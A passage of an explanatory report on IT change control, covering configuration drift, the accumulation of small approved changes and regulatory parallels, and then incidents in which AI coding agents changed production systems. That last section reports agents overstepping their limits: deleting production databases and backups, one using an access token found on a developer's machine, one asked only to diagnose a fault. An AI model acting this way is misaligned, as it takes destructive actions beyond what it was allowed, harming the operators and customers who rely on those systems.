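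### Replacing servers instead of repairing them

A server that engineers repair for years collects changes that similar servers lack. Some teams avoid this by never altering a running server, an approach known as immutable infrastructure. They build an image, a complete copy of a server's disk, from the declared configuration, test it and start new servers from it. They then move customers' traffic to the new servers and delete the old ones. If they find a fault, they fix it in the next image.

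A manual edit then survives only until the next replacement. Checking for drift also becomes easier, because a program can compare one image number per server instead of thousands of settings. At Knight, the missed server would have had an old image number, but someone would still have had to check it. Going back to the previous image would have restored Power Peg, just as removing the new code did.

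The approach suits web servers better than databases, whose contents have to outlive the machine. It also depends on a complete record. Johnson and colleagues recommend keeping enough information about each component to rebuild it from scratch. Replacing components regularly tests whether a team has done so.

Many teams seem to want this ability but haven't tested it. In a 2026 survey by Firefly, which sells cloud management tools, practitioners ranked immutability and confidence in rebuilding as the main benefit of infrastructure as code. Only 11 per cent had a tested and validated disaster recovery plan, according to Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026).

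### How common is drift?

The same survey, one of the few recent sources of figures on drift, found that 48 per cent of teams change production outside their code several times a week. About one in five has no process for detecting or correcting drift, and 7 per cent can correct it automatically within an hour.

These figures are probably a better guide to how often teams bypass their code than to how much harm this causes. Firefly sells drift detection, and its report *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) describes the respondents only as "hundreds of infrastructure professionals". The two articles also give different figures for the damage. One reports that 35 per cent of respondents linked drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year, and the other reports that a third linked it to a single costly incident. Bhagvanthakur cites an older claim that two-thirds of organisations experience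 drift every week, but that claim also comes from Firefly, in a report published in 2024.

A survey also can't count the changes that respondents don't know about. For a firmer estimate, researchers would have to scan a random sample of production systems and count the settings that differ from the code. Even so, the survey suggests that infrequent checks leave engineers a lot of drift to correct. A team that bypasses its code twice a week makes about 52 such changes between half-yearly reviews, and by then the engineers may have forgotten why they made the early ones.

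### What a drift tool can undo or miss

Automatic correction is dangerous when the running system is right and the code is out of date. On Wednesday, the shoe shop's code still has product reviews switched on. A tool that enforced the code would turn them back on and let the attackers in again, a day before the patch arrived. Yang and colleagues warn that infrastructure tools overwrite changes made outside them at the next update.

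The shop can guard against this by keeping the emergency record open until someone has updated the code. Until then, the on-call engineer can pause correction for that one setting, with an expiry date so the pause doesn't become permanent. SP 800-53's optional control CM-3(5) requires an automatic response to unauthorised changes but lets the organisation decide what the response is. An alert may be safer than a reversal for settings that engineers often need to change in an emergency.

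A drift tool can also miss whole components. Terraform checks only what it manages, so it would miss a server that somebody had created by hand. It also would not have found Knight's missing code if technicians had copied that code onto the servers separately, because Terraform checks a server's outward settings, not every file on its disk. Control CM-08 of SP 800-53, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, therefore also requires an inventory of all the system's components. Johnson and colleagues advise scanning the network for equipment that is missing from the inventory, such as a router that a technician installed for a test and forgot. They also recommend a manual process for any component that the automated tools can't read.

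Yang and colleagues try to find unmanaged components through the cloud provider's audit log, which records changes whether or not they were made through Terraform. Their system, NSync, uses an AI model to infer what the engineer intended and then edits the code to match. In 372 test cases, its first edit was correct 80 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a general-purpose AI agent. When NSync was given three attempts, at least one was correct in 97 per cent of cases, but someone would still have to identify the correct one. A correct edit only describes the change, so a reviewer also has to decide whether the change should stay.

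If a drift check returns an empty list, there may be no differences, or the tool may have failed to read the system. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested how faulty tools affect AI agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. When one of the agent's tools silently returned wrong information, its success rate fell from 50 to 40 per cent at detecting incidents and from 22 to 11 per cent at locating the cause. Their remedy is to require evidence from two different tools before the agent reaches a conclusion. A team can test its own drift check by making a harmless change and seeing whether an alert arrives.

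These precautions don't help when people approve every change and update the code each time. Suppose two computers belonging to suppliers could connect to the shop's stock system when the shop last reviewed its baseline, and it has since approved 40 separate requests, each to add one more computer. The code and the firewall now both allow 42, so the drift tool reports no difference, although nobody considered whether 42 outside computers should have access. The shop would have to compare its current code with the old baseline to notice this.

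## How do small approved changes add up to a large unreviewed one, and what can limit the total?

The shop's 40 approvals for suppliers' computers illustrate accumulation, the combined effect of many changes since the last reviewed baseline, each within its own approval. Nobody broke a rule, and every record is accurate. But if a single request had covered all 40 computers, somebody would probably have asked why so many needed access.

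Small changes can add up in several ways, and a control that works against one may be useless against another. For example, a limit on how far one setting can increase does not prevent a dangerous combination of two settings that are each safe alone.

### How the total grows

In the simplest case, engineers keep changing one setting in the same direction. Suppose the shoe shop's database accepts up to 1,000 connections from the shop's programs at a time. If the programs need more, some have to wait and pages load slowly, so the shop has a template that lets an engineer raise the limit by 10 per cent whenever 80 per cent of it is in use. The reviewers who approved the template correctly reasoned that a server that could handle 1,000 connections could also handle 1,100.

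Engineers calculate the 10 per cent from the current limit, so each increase is a little bigger than the one before. After n uses, the limit is 1,000 × 1.1ⁿ. Eight uses bring it to about 2,144, more than double the 1,000 that the reviewers considered. A smaller step only delays this. At 5 per cent, the limit takes fifteen uses to double instead of eight.

Each connection needs about 10 megabytes of memory, and the server has 16 gigabytes free, enough for 1,600 connections. The fifth use of the template raises the limit to 1,611, but nothing goes wrong that day because the shop has only about 1,170 connections open. It still has only about 1,560 open at the eighth use, so all eight changes are closed as successful. Then the Christmas sale pushes the number past 1,600, and the database runs out of memory and crashes for everyone. If the limit had stayed at 1,464, some customers would only have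 had to wait for a page.

Changes can also interact. Suppose an insurer keeps its public website apart from its customer database, so that someone who breaks into the website can't reach customers' records. The insurer's template allows one new firewall rule at a time, letting one named machine connect to another. In March an engineer lets the website connect to a reporting server, where staff upload figures for a page on how quickly the company pays claims. In September another engineer lets the reporting server connect to the customer database to calculate the figures itself. Each rule is sensible, but together they open a path from the website to the database. An intruder would still have to break into the reporting server, but the firewall would no longer prevent the attempt.

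The insurer adds 60 rules in a year. Judging each one separately takes 60 decisions, but they form 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs, any of which could be dangerous. A path can also run through several machines, so it may depend on three or more rules, and there are 34,220 ways to choose three rules out of 60. Nobody could check all these combinations by hand.

Sometimes the small changes are parts of a single project. Suppose the insurer wants to move its customer records to another company's data centre. Using templates, its engineers add storage there, open a firewall rule, copy a backup across, and switch one program at a time to the new copy. After two months the records have moved, although nobody ever submitted a request to move them. A team might work this way to avoid the board, but it might also have good intentions. An article on the website Continuous Delivery (2010) advises teams to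 break work into "many small, incremental, low-risk changes" and to use standard changes where appropriate. Rogers likewise split its core network upgrade into phases and rated the sixth separately.

A template can also remain approved after the conditions reviewers considered have changed. Suppose a new version of the shop's checkout program needs 20 megabytes per connection instead of 10. The server now has room for only 800 connections, so the original limit of 1,000 is already too high, even if nobody has used the template. The next engineer who uses it will make the problem worse, even while following every step correctly.

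### Creeping change in heavy industry

Engineers who try to prevent fires and explosions at industrial plants call this problem "creeping change". The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines it as small, gradual changes that nobody sees or plans but that can add up to a significant one.

In *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, Goff and Holroyd (2017) link creeping change to several major accidents. In one, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 after leaking or overflowing fuel caught fire, killing 14 service personnel. Fuel leaks on Nimrods had increased fourfold since 1983, to around 40 a year, but nobody had analysed the trend. Staff regarded leaks on large old aircraft as inevitable and treated earlier incidents as one-offs.

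Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had parked trailers for maintenance workers near hazardous equipment during shutdowns for 30 years without anyone questioning it. Goff and Holroyd also describe a power station whose ageing "steam dump" had begun to cause problems because the station now used it more often than its designers had intended. Demands on the equipment had grown without any change to the equipment itself, much like the shop's connection limit after the new checkout program.

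Standard changes are easier to track than creeping change because engineers plan and record each one, so a program can add them up from the change log. At the Texas City refinery, staff gradually came to treat written procedures as optional, and a refinery has no comparable log of that kind of change.

### The case for small changes

Many software engineers would object that small changes are the safe ones, and that rules limiting their total will push teams back towards large, rare releases. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains the reasoning. A small change usually affects a small part of the system, which limits the damage from a mistake. It is easier to understand beforehand and needs less testing. If something breaks, the team knows what it changed last and can quickly reverse it. Frequent changes also give the team regular practice with its release tools. The team can also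 install a new feature switched off, or try it on one server before the rest.

Adding changes one at a time also makes some interactions between them easier to trace. If the insurer installed all 60 firewall rules in one night and a program failed the next morning, an engineer looking for an interaction between two rules would have 1,770 pairs to check. If the insurer added the rules one at a time and the program first failed after the last one, the engineer would have to check only the 59 pairs that include that rule.

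The measurements supporting this argument are weaker than the reasoning behind it. Neither O'Reilly nor Continuous Delivery gives failure rates, and the FCA's and DORA's findings fit the argument but don't isolate the effect of change size. The argument is still convincing for faults that appear soon after the change.

The shop's fifth increase and the insurer's September rule both worked, so the engineers had no fault of that kind to trace or reverse. Small steps lower the risk of each change, but nobody has assessed their combined effect. When the database crashes, undoing the latest increase will only bring the limit back to 1,949, and an engineer would have to undo four increases to make it safe.

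To limit the total, a board can approve the overall change once and let the team make it in as many small steps as it likes. Continuous Delivery recommends something close to this. It suggests that teams invite the relevant board members to their planning meetings and keep approvers up to date on the project plan. That would work for the insurer's move to another data centre, which somebody must have planned, but not for the connection limit, which eight engineers changed in response to eight warnings without an overall plan.

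### Measuring from the last review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written guidance on accumulated changes to medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must submit a notification called a 510(k), and FDA must clear the device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer can then change the software without a new 510(k), unless a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change to the device's intended use.

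Many minor updates could together make a device very different from the version FDA cleared. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) therefore advises manufacturers to compare each modified device with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the previous version. If the changes together reach the threshold for a new 510(k), the manufacturer should submit one, even if the latest change is trivial. Otherwise, it must document the change but can proceed without a new submission.

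The shop could adopt the same rule by comparing every proposed connection limit with 1,000, the last reviewed figure, and sending any request above 1,300 to a reviewer. The third use of the template would raise the limit to 1,331, so it would need a review, well before the limit became dangerous. For the insurer, the comparison would produce a list of the rules added since the last review. The reviewer would have the right information but would still have to notice one dangerous pair in a long list.

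This control fails if the baseline resets without a review. If the shop copies its live settings into a new baseline every three months, the count restarts from the current limit. A reviewer can also reset it by accident. Suppose the reviewer of the eighth increase sees only that the limit will rise from 1,949 to 2,144 and approves it as a modest adjustment. The reviewed limit would then be 2,144, although the reviewer never learned that it had started at 1,000. The request form could prevent this by showing the last reviewed limit beside the current one.

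FDA deals with this by asking manufacturers to describe earlier changes in the new 510(k), including changes that didn't need their own submission, if the original 510(k) would have covered that kind of detail. For example, a manufacturer should include a reworded warning label but need not include a different resistor on a circuit board. The guidance is not binding, and the manufacturer makes the comparison itself. Much also depends on the word "significantly", which has no numerical threshold. FDA may learn of the smaller changes only from the next submission or when an inspector asks for the records.

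US nuclear regulation takes the opposite approach to the baseline. A rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator of a nuclear plant make some changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which revised the rule, the operator should judge a proposed change against the plant as it now stands, including earlier changes, rather than as it was when licensed. The NRC reasoned that decisions should rest on complete and accurate information, which is sensible because an engineer fitting a new pump needs to know which pipes are there today. But this comparison doesn't show how much the plant has changed since its last full review, so an organisation also needs to compare the present system with the one it last reviewed as a whole.

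### Capping the total

Before 1999, a US nuclear operator needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC had already considered. The NRC found that a strict reading of this rule caused a lot of work with no clear safety benefit, so it began to allow "minimal" increases without approval.

The NRC used a formula to define a "minimal" increase in the radiation dose that people would receive in an accident. The increase can be no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the present calculated dose and the legal limit, and the new dose must stay within a guideline for that type of accident. In one of the NRC's examples, a fuel-handling accident would give a person's thyroid a dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The legal limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. A change that raised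 the dose to 65 rem would need approval because the increase of 40 rem exceeds 27.5 rem, which is 10 per cent of the 275 rem gap.

However, the baseline moves with each change, so two separate changes of 20 rem each could reach the same 65 rem without approval. The first would be within the 27.5 rem allowed, and the second, starting from 45 rem, would be within the 25.5 rem allowed. The guideline of 75 rem would stop the series soon afterwards.

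The NRC had already written that it was "concerned about the potential cumulative effect of minimal increases", and had proposed that operators report the effects of their changes so that its staff could assess the total. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and some feared having to put numbers on judgements they had made in words. The NRC dropped the proposal because it judged that the new criteria and the existing duty to update each plant's safety report made the extra work unwarranted.

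This position is reasonable for radiation doses, because each permitted increase is smaller than the last and the total can't exceed the limit. It is less convincing for accident frequency, where "minimal" has no numerical definition. An accident must stay in its broad frequency category, such as accidents not expected during the life of the plant, but several small increases could fit within one category.

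The shop could use the formula by letting engineers raise the connection limit by 10 per cent of the difference between the current limit and 1,600. The table compares this with two other ways to define the 10 per cent.

| Uses of the template | 10 per cent of the current limit | 10 per cent of the last reviewed limit | 10 per cent of the room left below 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
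| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,060 |
| 4 | 1,464 | 1,400 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 1,500 | 1,246 |
| 7 | 1,949 | 1,700 | 1,313 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 1,800 | 1,342 |

Under the shop's actual template, the steps get bigger as the limit approaches the dangerous level. Basing each step on the reviewed limit stops the compounding, but the limit still passes 1,600 on the seventh use. With the nuclear formula, the limit never reaches 1,600, provided that somebody has worked out the right ceiling and revises it when the software changes. The steps eventually become too small to be useful, so the engineer has to request a normal change at the point when a review is most needed.

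An organisation can also cap how often staff use a template, but this works badly if the count restarts each period. A cap of two uses a quarter allows eight a year, enough to more than double the connection limit. The cap should cover all uses since the last review.

Capping the number of firewall rules is a poor way to prevent dangerous combinations, because the insurer's path needed only two rules. A very low cap can turn the reviews into a formality. The insurer adds about five rules a month, so reviewing at every third rule would mean 20 reviews a year, almost all of harmless rules, and the reviewer would probably start approving them out of habit. This could be worse than having no cap, because each habitual approval would also reset the count.

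### Expiry dates

A change with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. If the insurer's March rule had expired in June because nobody wanted the claims page any more, the September rule would not have opened a path to the website. Increases to the connection limit for a sale could also lapse when the sale ends, so that the next increase starts from 1,000 again.

Expiry has its own risks. If the limit dropped automatically from 1,464 to 1,000 while the shop had 1,100 connections open, customers would wait needlessly. Warning the engineer a week earlier would avoid this. Engineers may also renew everything without checking, especially if dozens of reminders arrive together and renewing takes one click while investigating takes an hour.

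The template can also expire. To renew it, someone would have to check whether a connection still needs 10 megabytes, which would reveal the problem with the new checkout program. But if the template lapsed, the increases engineers had already made would stay in place.

### Reviewing linked changes together

The insurer's move to another data centre would be easier to spot if each request had to name the project it served. A program could then group requests that name the same project and send them to the people who would have reviewed the move if it had been submitted as a single change. A team trying to avoid review could leave out the name or invent several, so the program should also look for other links, such as the same team opening connections to the same new data centre.

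Evaluating changes as a group can also hide risks. The NRC was concerned that if an operator evaluated several changes together, the benefits of some could offset the harm from others, and the whole set would go ahead without approval. The FDA avoids this by asking manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

Project names wouldn't have linked the two firewall rules, which different engineers added six months apart for different reasons. They wouldn't have linked the eight connection increases either, although a program could easily have grouped those by server and setting.

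### Checking the whole system

An organisation can check the system that results from its changes instead of looking for links between them. The insurer could require that no chain of permitted connections ever leads from the public website to the customer database. To test this, a program can start at the website and find every machine the firewall rules let it connect to, then every machine those can connect to, and so on until it finds no new ones. This covers chains of any length without examining the 1,770 pairs one by one.

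If the insurer ran this check before each new rule went live, it would pass the March rule and stop the September one. The shop could similarly multiply each proposed connection limit by the memory needed per connection and compare the result with the memory available, which would block the fifth increase.

Of these controls, a check of the whole system is the most promising, because it catches both problems at the change that creates them and lets harmless changes through. But it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down, and it depends on accurate information. The shop's check would pass a dangerous limit if it still used a figure of 10 megabytes per connection after the new checkout program arrived. The insurer's check would miss a path through a machine that wasn't in its inventory.

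People can also weaken the check itself. The NRC described how a nuclear operator might first revise its method of analysis, then make a physical change that passed only under the revised method. So the NRC applied 50.59 to changes of method too. An IT department needs a similar rule, because if an engineer can add an exception to the insurer's condition as a standard change, exceptions will accumulate instead of firewall rules.

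The NRC now proposes to relax this safeguard as part of a broad revision of its reactor licensing rules, announced in July 2026 (NRC, 2026). According to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026), operators with an acceptable programme for verifying their methods could make some changes to those methods without the NRC review now required. They could also use calculated risk figures to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Such figures would be easier to add up than verbal judgements, so they could help control the cumulative increase if the NRC required someone to total them. The revision was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

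### Audits and scheduled reviews

An auditor who samples individual changes is likely to miss their cumulative effect. If the auditor checks 12 of the insurer's 60 firewall rules, the chance that the sample includes both dangerous rules is 12/60 × 11/59, or about 3.7 per cent. Even then, the auditor would have to notice the connection between them. All eight connection increases would pass such an audit, because each one complied with the template.

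Reviewers would do better to choose a machine at random and read every change that affected it since the last review. They would then see the eight increases in a row on the shop's database server, and the March and September rules together on the insurer's reporting server. Nuclear operators already send the NRC a summary of the changes they evaluated themselves at least every 24 months, and NRC (2021) provides guidance for staff who review those evaluations.

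A scheduled review covers the whole system even if nothing has gone wrong. Goff and Holroyd developed one for creeping change by adapting a common type of safety study, in which people from several disciplines use a list of keywords to discuss what could go wrong. Their version adds open questions and covers changes to equipment, processes and the workforce, as well as the ageing of the plant. They recommend using it in a plant's regular reviews, or earlier if many changes have built up.

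They tried the method for a day at each of three sites run by the energy company Centrica. The teams found a study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post, and a procedure that needed rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. At one site, a gas terminal that had recently updated its main hazard study, the team still found problems, some of which came from changes that staff had made to solve earlier ones.

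In the trials, the review worked best on a whole site or a large part of one, where many changes could have built up. Scoring each problem for likelihood and severity added so little that the researchers stopped doing it. Staff who worked with the equipment every day were especially helpful, and one offshore worker who attended for an afternoon contributed a great deal. The researchers helped run the trials of their own method and had no comparison group. Their results show that the method can find overlooked problems, but not that it prevents accidents or finds more than an ordinary review would.

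The shop could hold a similar review with its database engineer, on-call staff and warehouse manager. Before the meeting, a program could list every setting that had repeatedly moved in the same direction, and the connection limit would be near the top of the list. The staff could add what the log doesn't contain, such as which systems now do more work than they were designed to do. They would be less reliable at finding the insurer's path, because one of them would have to remember both rules.

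A yearly review may also come too late. If engineers raise the connection limit twice a quarter, it becomes dangerous in the third quarter. The shop could hold the review early whenever a setting has moved by more than an agreed amount since the last review.

### Do the rules for computer changes cover the total?

FedRAMP has cloud providers classify changes one at a time, and its 2026 notification rules don't cover the combined effect of several changes. Both examples would normally count as routine recurring changes, a class that includes tuning performance settings and updating firewall rules. These changes don't require notification, so customers would not be told about the eight increases or the 60 rules. The provider would have evidence of how it classified each change, but no one would have classified the combined result.

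A change has to happen regularly to count as routine and get the lightest treatment, so the more often a provider adds firewall rules, the more clearly each new rule qualifies. A later independent assessment might find the path to the customer database, but the notification rules don't require anyone to look for it.

The university policies also assess changes mostly one at a time. Virginia Tech's questionnaire asks whether a change overlaps with others, which could catch two changes planned for the same night but probably not two rules added six months apart. Some existing practices would help indirectly, including Virginia Tech's periodic reassessment of procedures, the audits of standard changes at the University of North Carolina, and the baseline reviews that NIST's controls call for. None of them limits how far standard changes may alter a system before somebody reviews the total. Cumulative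 thresholds, caps on repeated use and compulsory project names are still proposals for standard changes, though FDA and the NRC have written down versions of some of them for other fields.

FedRAMP could adapt FDA's approach by requiring providers to compare their service regularly with its last assessed state and classify the whole difference as if it were one change. A provider must announce a transformative change at least 30 business days before starting it, which is impossible if most of the change has already happened in small steps. The provider could instead give notice before the step that would make the total change transformative, and delay that step until the notice period ends.

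## What has happened when AI agents changed production systems?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by issuing commands or calling tools. In most of the incidents that have become public, an agent made one large change, usually a deletion, of a kind that would normally need individual approval. Agents could also do harm through an accumulation of small changes, since an agent could add in minutes as many firewall rules as the insurer's engineers added in a year, which was 60.

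### How much change do agents start?

Three organisations publish counts, and their figures range from under 1 per cent to more than half, largely because they count different things. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, counts deployments, each of which puts a version of a program on the servers that run it. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a program's shared code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on the records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams that use the company's software.

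| Source and date | What counts as an agent's change | Agents' share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, September 2026 | A deployment that a coding agent started | More than 50 per cent | Includes previews, which customers never see |
| Amplifying, December 2026 | A public pull request with a visible sign of an agent | 17.8 per cent | Leaves out private code and agents that leave no sign |
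| Faros, March 2026 | A pull request that an agent wrote and submitted without a person initiating it | Under 1 per cent | Leaves out agents working at a developer's request |

Vercel's figure has risen fastest. In a June 2026 press release, Vercel said agents started more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3 per cent six months earlier. The September figure was also given only as "more than 50 per cent", so it is unclear whether the share grew over the summer. The platform handles about six million deployments a day, according to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), so agents start more than three million. But paddo points out that many of these are previews, temporary copies for checking a change before release. Vercel also sells tools for coding agents, so its customers probably use agents more than most organisations do.

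All three sources count only code that passes through a repository or deployment system. They omit commands that an agent sends directly to a live database or cloud account, which caused the worst of the incidents below.

### Changes merged without review

Faros reported that 31.3 per cent more pull requests were merged without review by a person or an AI tool when teams used AI most. It compared each team's two quarters of highest AI use with its two quarters of lowest use.

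The 31.3 per cent figure is the increase in unreviewed merges, not their share of all merges. A team that went from 100 unreviewed merges to 131 would fit it, whether the team merged 200 changes in all or 20,000. Developers also merged 16.2 per cent more pull requests each, so if the 31.3 per cent refers to a count, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13 per cent, for example from 10.0 to 11.3 per cent of merges. Merged code also hasn't necessarily been deployed. The claim by paddo that "a third more changes now reach production having been read by nobody" goes beyond the data, because in the tenth of Faros's sample that recorded deployments, the number of deployments fell by about 11 per cent.

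Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which uses the most recent twelve months of records, reports a larger increase in unreviewed merges than the earlier report did, at 76.3 per cent. Incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5 per cent, compared with 242.7 per cent in the earlier report, but monthly incidents rose by 125.4 per cent because teams merge so many more changes.

The earlier figure of 242.7 per cent deserves little weight. In the same report, monthly incidents rose by 57.9 per cent. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, but merges per developer rose. The most likely explanation is that the measures cover different companies, since Faros published any measure for which it had data from at least six companies.

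Neither data set shows that skipping review caused the incidents. As paddo notes, Faros doesn't match individual changes with their later failures. Between the two reports, unreviewed merges grew faster while incidents per change grew much more slowly. If missing reviews were the main cause, one would expect the opposite.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on record for 44.3 per cent of 230 agent pull requests that projects of some size merged in May and early June 2026. There is no matching figure for people's pull requests, and the developer who set the agent its task may have read the result without recording a review.

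### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had used Kiro to make changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

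Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which somebody had made too broad by mistake. Nothing enforced the two-person rule on an agent acting with an engineer's access.

Amazon rejects the newspaper's account. It attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same error could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also calls the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

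Amazon is right that a person set the permissions wrongly and that a careless engineer could have done the same damage. The permissions explain why the agent could delete a live environment, but not why it chose to. They also don't show whether an engineer with the same task and access would have done so. To settle that, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and engineers with equal access cause interruptions, which its statement doesn't do.

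Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. Read literally, this means a second person checks who or what receives access, which would have caught the wrong permissions. The statement leaves open whether anyone must also approve each change made with that access.

### PocketOS, spring 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, announced that an AI agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to Railway, which hosted the database.

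It is unclear whether anyone at PocketOS meant to give the agent that power. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as "allowed to operate with production-level access". But Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that the agent used a long-lived access token that it had found on a developer's machine and that covered the whole account. If so, PocketOS had left the token within reach but may never have decided to let the agent use it.

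Railway also lacked a safeguard for deletions made by programs. People who deleted a storage volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same command got no such period. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that its system ran any command from an authenticated program immediately because customers' deployment scripts relied on this. Somebody decides what a script will do before it runs, so Railway could reasonably treat its commands as already approved. An agent chooses its commands during the task, so nobody had decided on this deletion beforehand.

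Crane also reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted. But if its instructions included those rules, they were not enough without a limit on what it could delete.

Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, so the main harm was the interruption. The company then gave deletions by programs the same 48-hour window as deletions by people. Tom's Hardware interprets the blog post as an admission of some responsibility. The danger also existed without AI. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee tells the customer that such deletions are immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned.

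Unlike an approval requirement, the 48-hour period for undoing deletions doesn't slow any of them down. It works well for a live database because people notice within minutes that the database is missing. It would protect an old archive less well, because 48 hours could easily pass before anyone opened it.

### Smaller reports

Other accounts describe similar losses in less detail. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo says that the platform's built-in agent was asked only to analyse a connection error but deleted the database and the disk holding its data, then set up empty replacements. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups from a production database. Diagnosing a fault normally requires no change approval because it changes nothing, but this agent apparently had the access to make major changes.

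In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test database, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about the risks of unlimited permissions. An approval step might not have helped, because a reviewer would probably have agreed to a request to reset the test database unless the request showed which database the command would reach.

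Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a television production's server and wiped a finished season. The outlet marks the story as unconfirmed.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. One kept shoppers from paying, viewing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document for an internal meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times also reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

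Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the real cause was that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have, which it considers unrelated to AI. It doesn't identify the incident, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the bad advice did. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained about one outage that month, which Amazon blamed on "a software code deployment".

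According to Amazon, an engineer acted on bad advice from the AI tool, which changed nothing itself. Similarly, the engineers at Optus worked from a procedure that colleagues had since replaced. At Amazon, a record of who made the change would name only the engineer, so counts of changes made by agents miss cases like this one, in which the AI contributed before anyone filed a request.

### Did companies tighten approval afterwards?

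News reports and Amazon disagree about whether the company required senior approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cites a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, presents the rule as fact. Amazon says it has no such requirement and that reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools are false.

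The company seems to have added some checks. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. NDTV, citing Business Insider's description of internal documents, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

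As NDTV describes the reset, it depended on the system being changed, not on whether AI had helped. That would be consistent with Amazon's denial, which concerned only rules about AI tools. A rule based on the system is also easier to apply, because reviewers can check whether the checkout, for example, is on the list of 335 systems. Developers in Faros's sample accept about 60 per cent of the code that AI tools propose, so reviewers would struggle to separate "AI-assisted" changes from the rest, and an engineer in a hurry could leave the label off.

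None of these sources gives failure rates before and after a new rule. Even if incidents at Amazon fell during the 90 days, this would be weak evidence that the reviews worked. Four severe incidents in a week is unusual, so the following months would probably have been better anyway. Comparing the 335 systems with others would help a little, though Amazon chose them for their importance.

A senior engineer asked to sign off might have known that the wiki was out of date. But in Kiro's case, the two-person rule already existed and did not stop the change. At PocketOS, the agent sent its command without anyone filing a change to sign off. The useful fixes in both cases were narrower permissions and a way to undo deletions.

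More review can also add to delays. In Faros's earlier data, the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6 per cent as teams used more AI, and the median time in review rose more than fivefold. Faros argues that adding reviewers doesn't fix the underlying problem, and that companies should improve the code before it reaches reviewers. It still recommends some review for every change, by a person for high-risk systems and possibly by an AI tool for others. Faros sells products for managing AI-written code, but its worry about overloaded reviewers is reasonable.

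Human approval can also miss a lot. On its page about code quality, Faros says it ran an AI reviewer on 28 of its merged pull requests that people had already approved, and found critical problems in all 28. The tool may have rated minor problems as critical, so a count of how many of the 28 later failed would have made the test more informative.

### One large change or many small ones?

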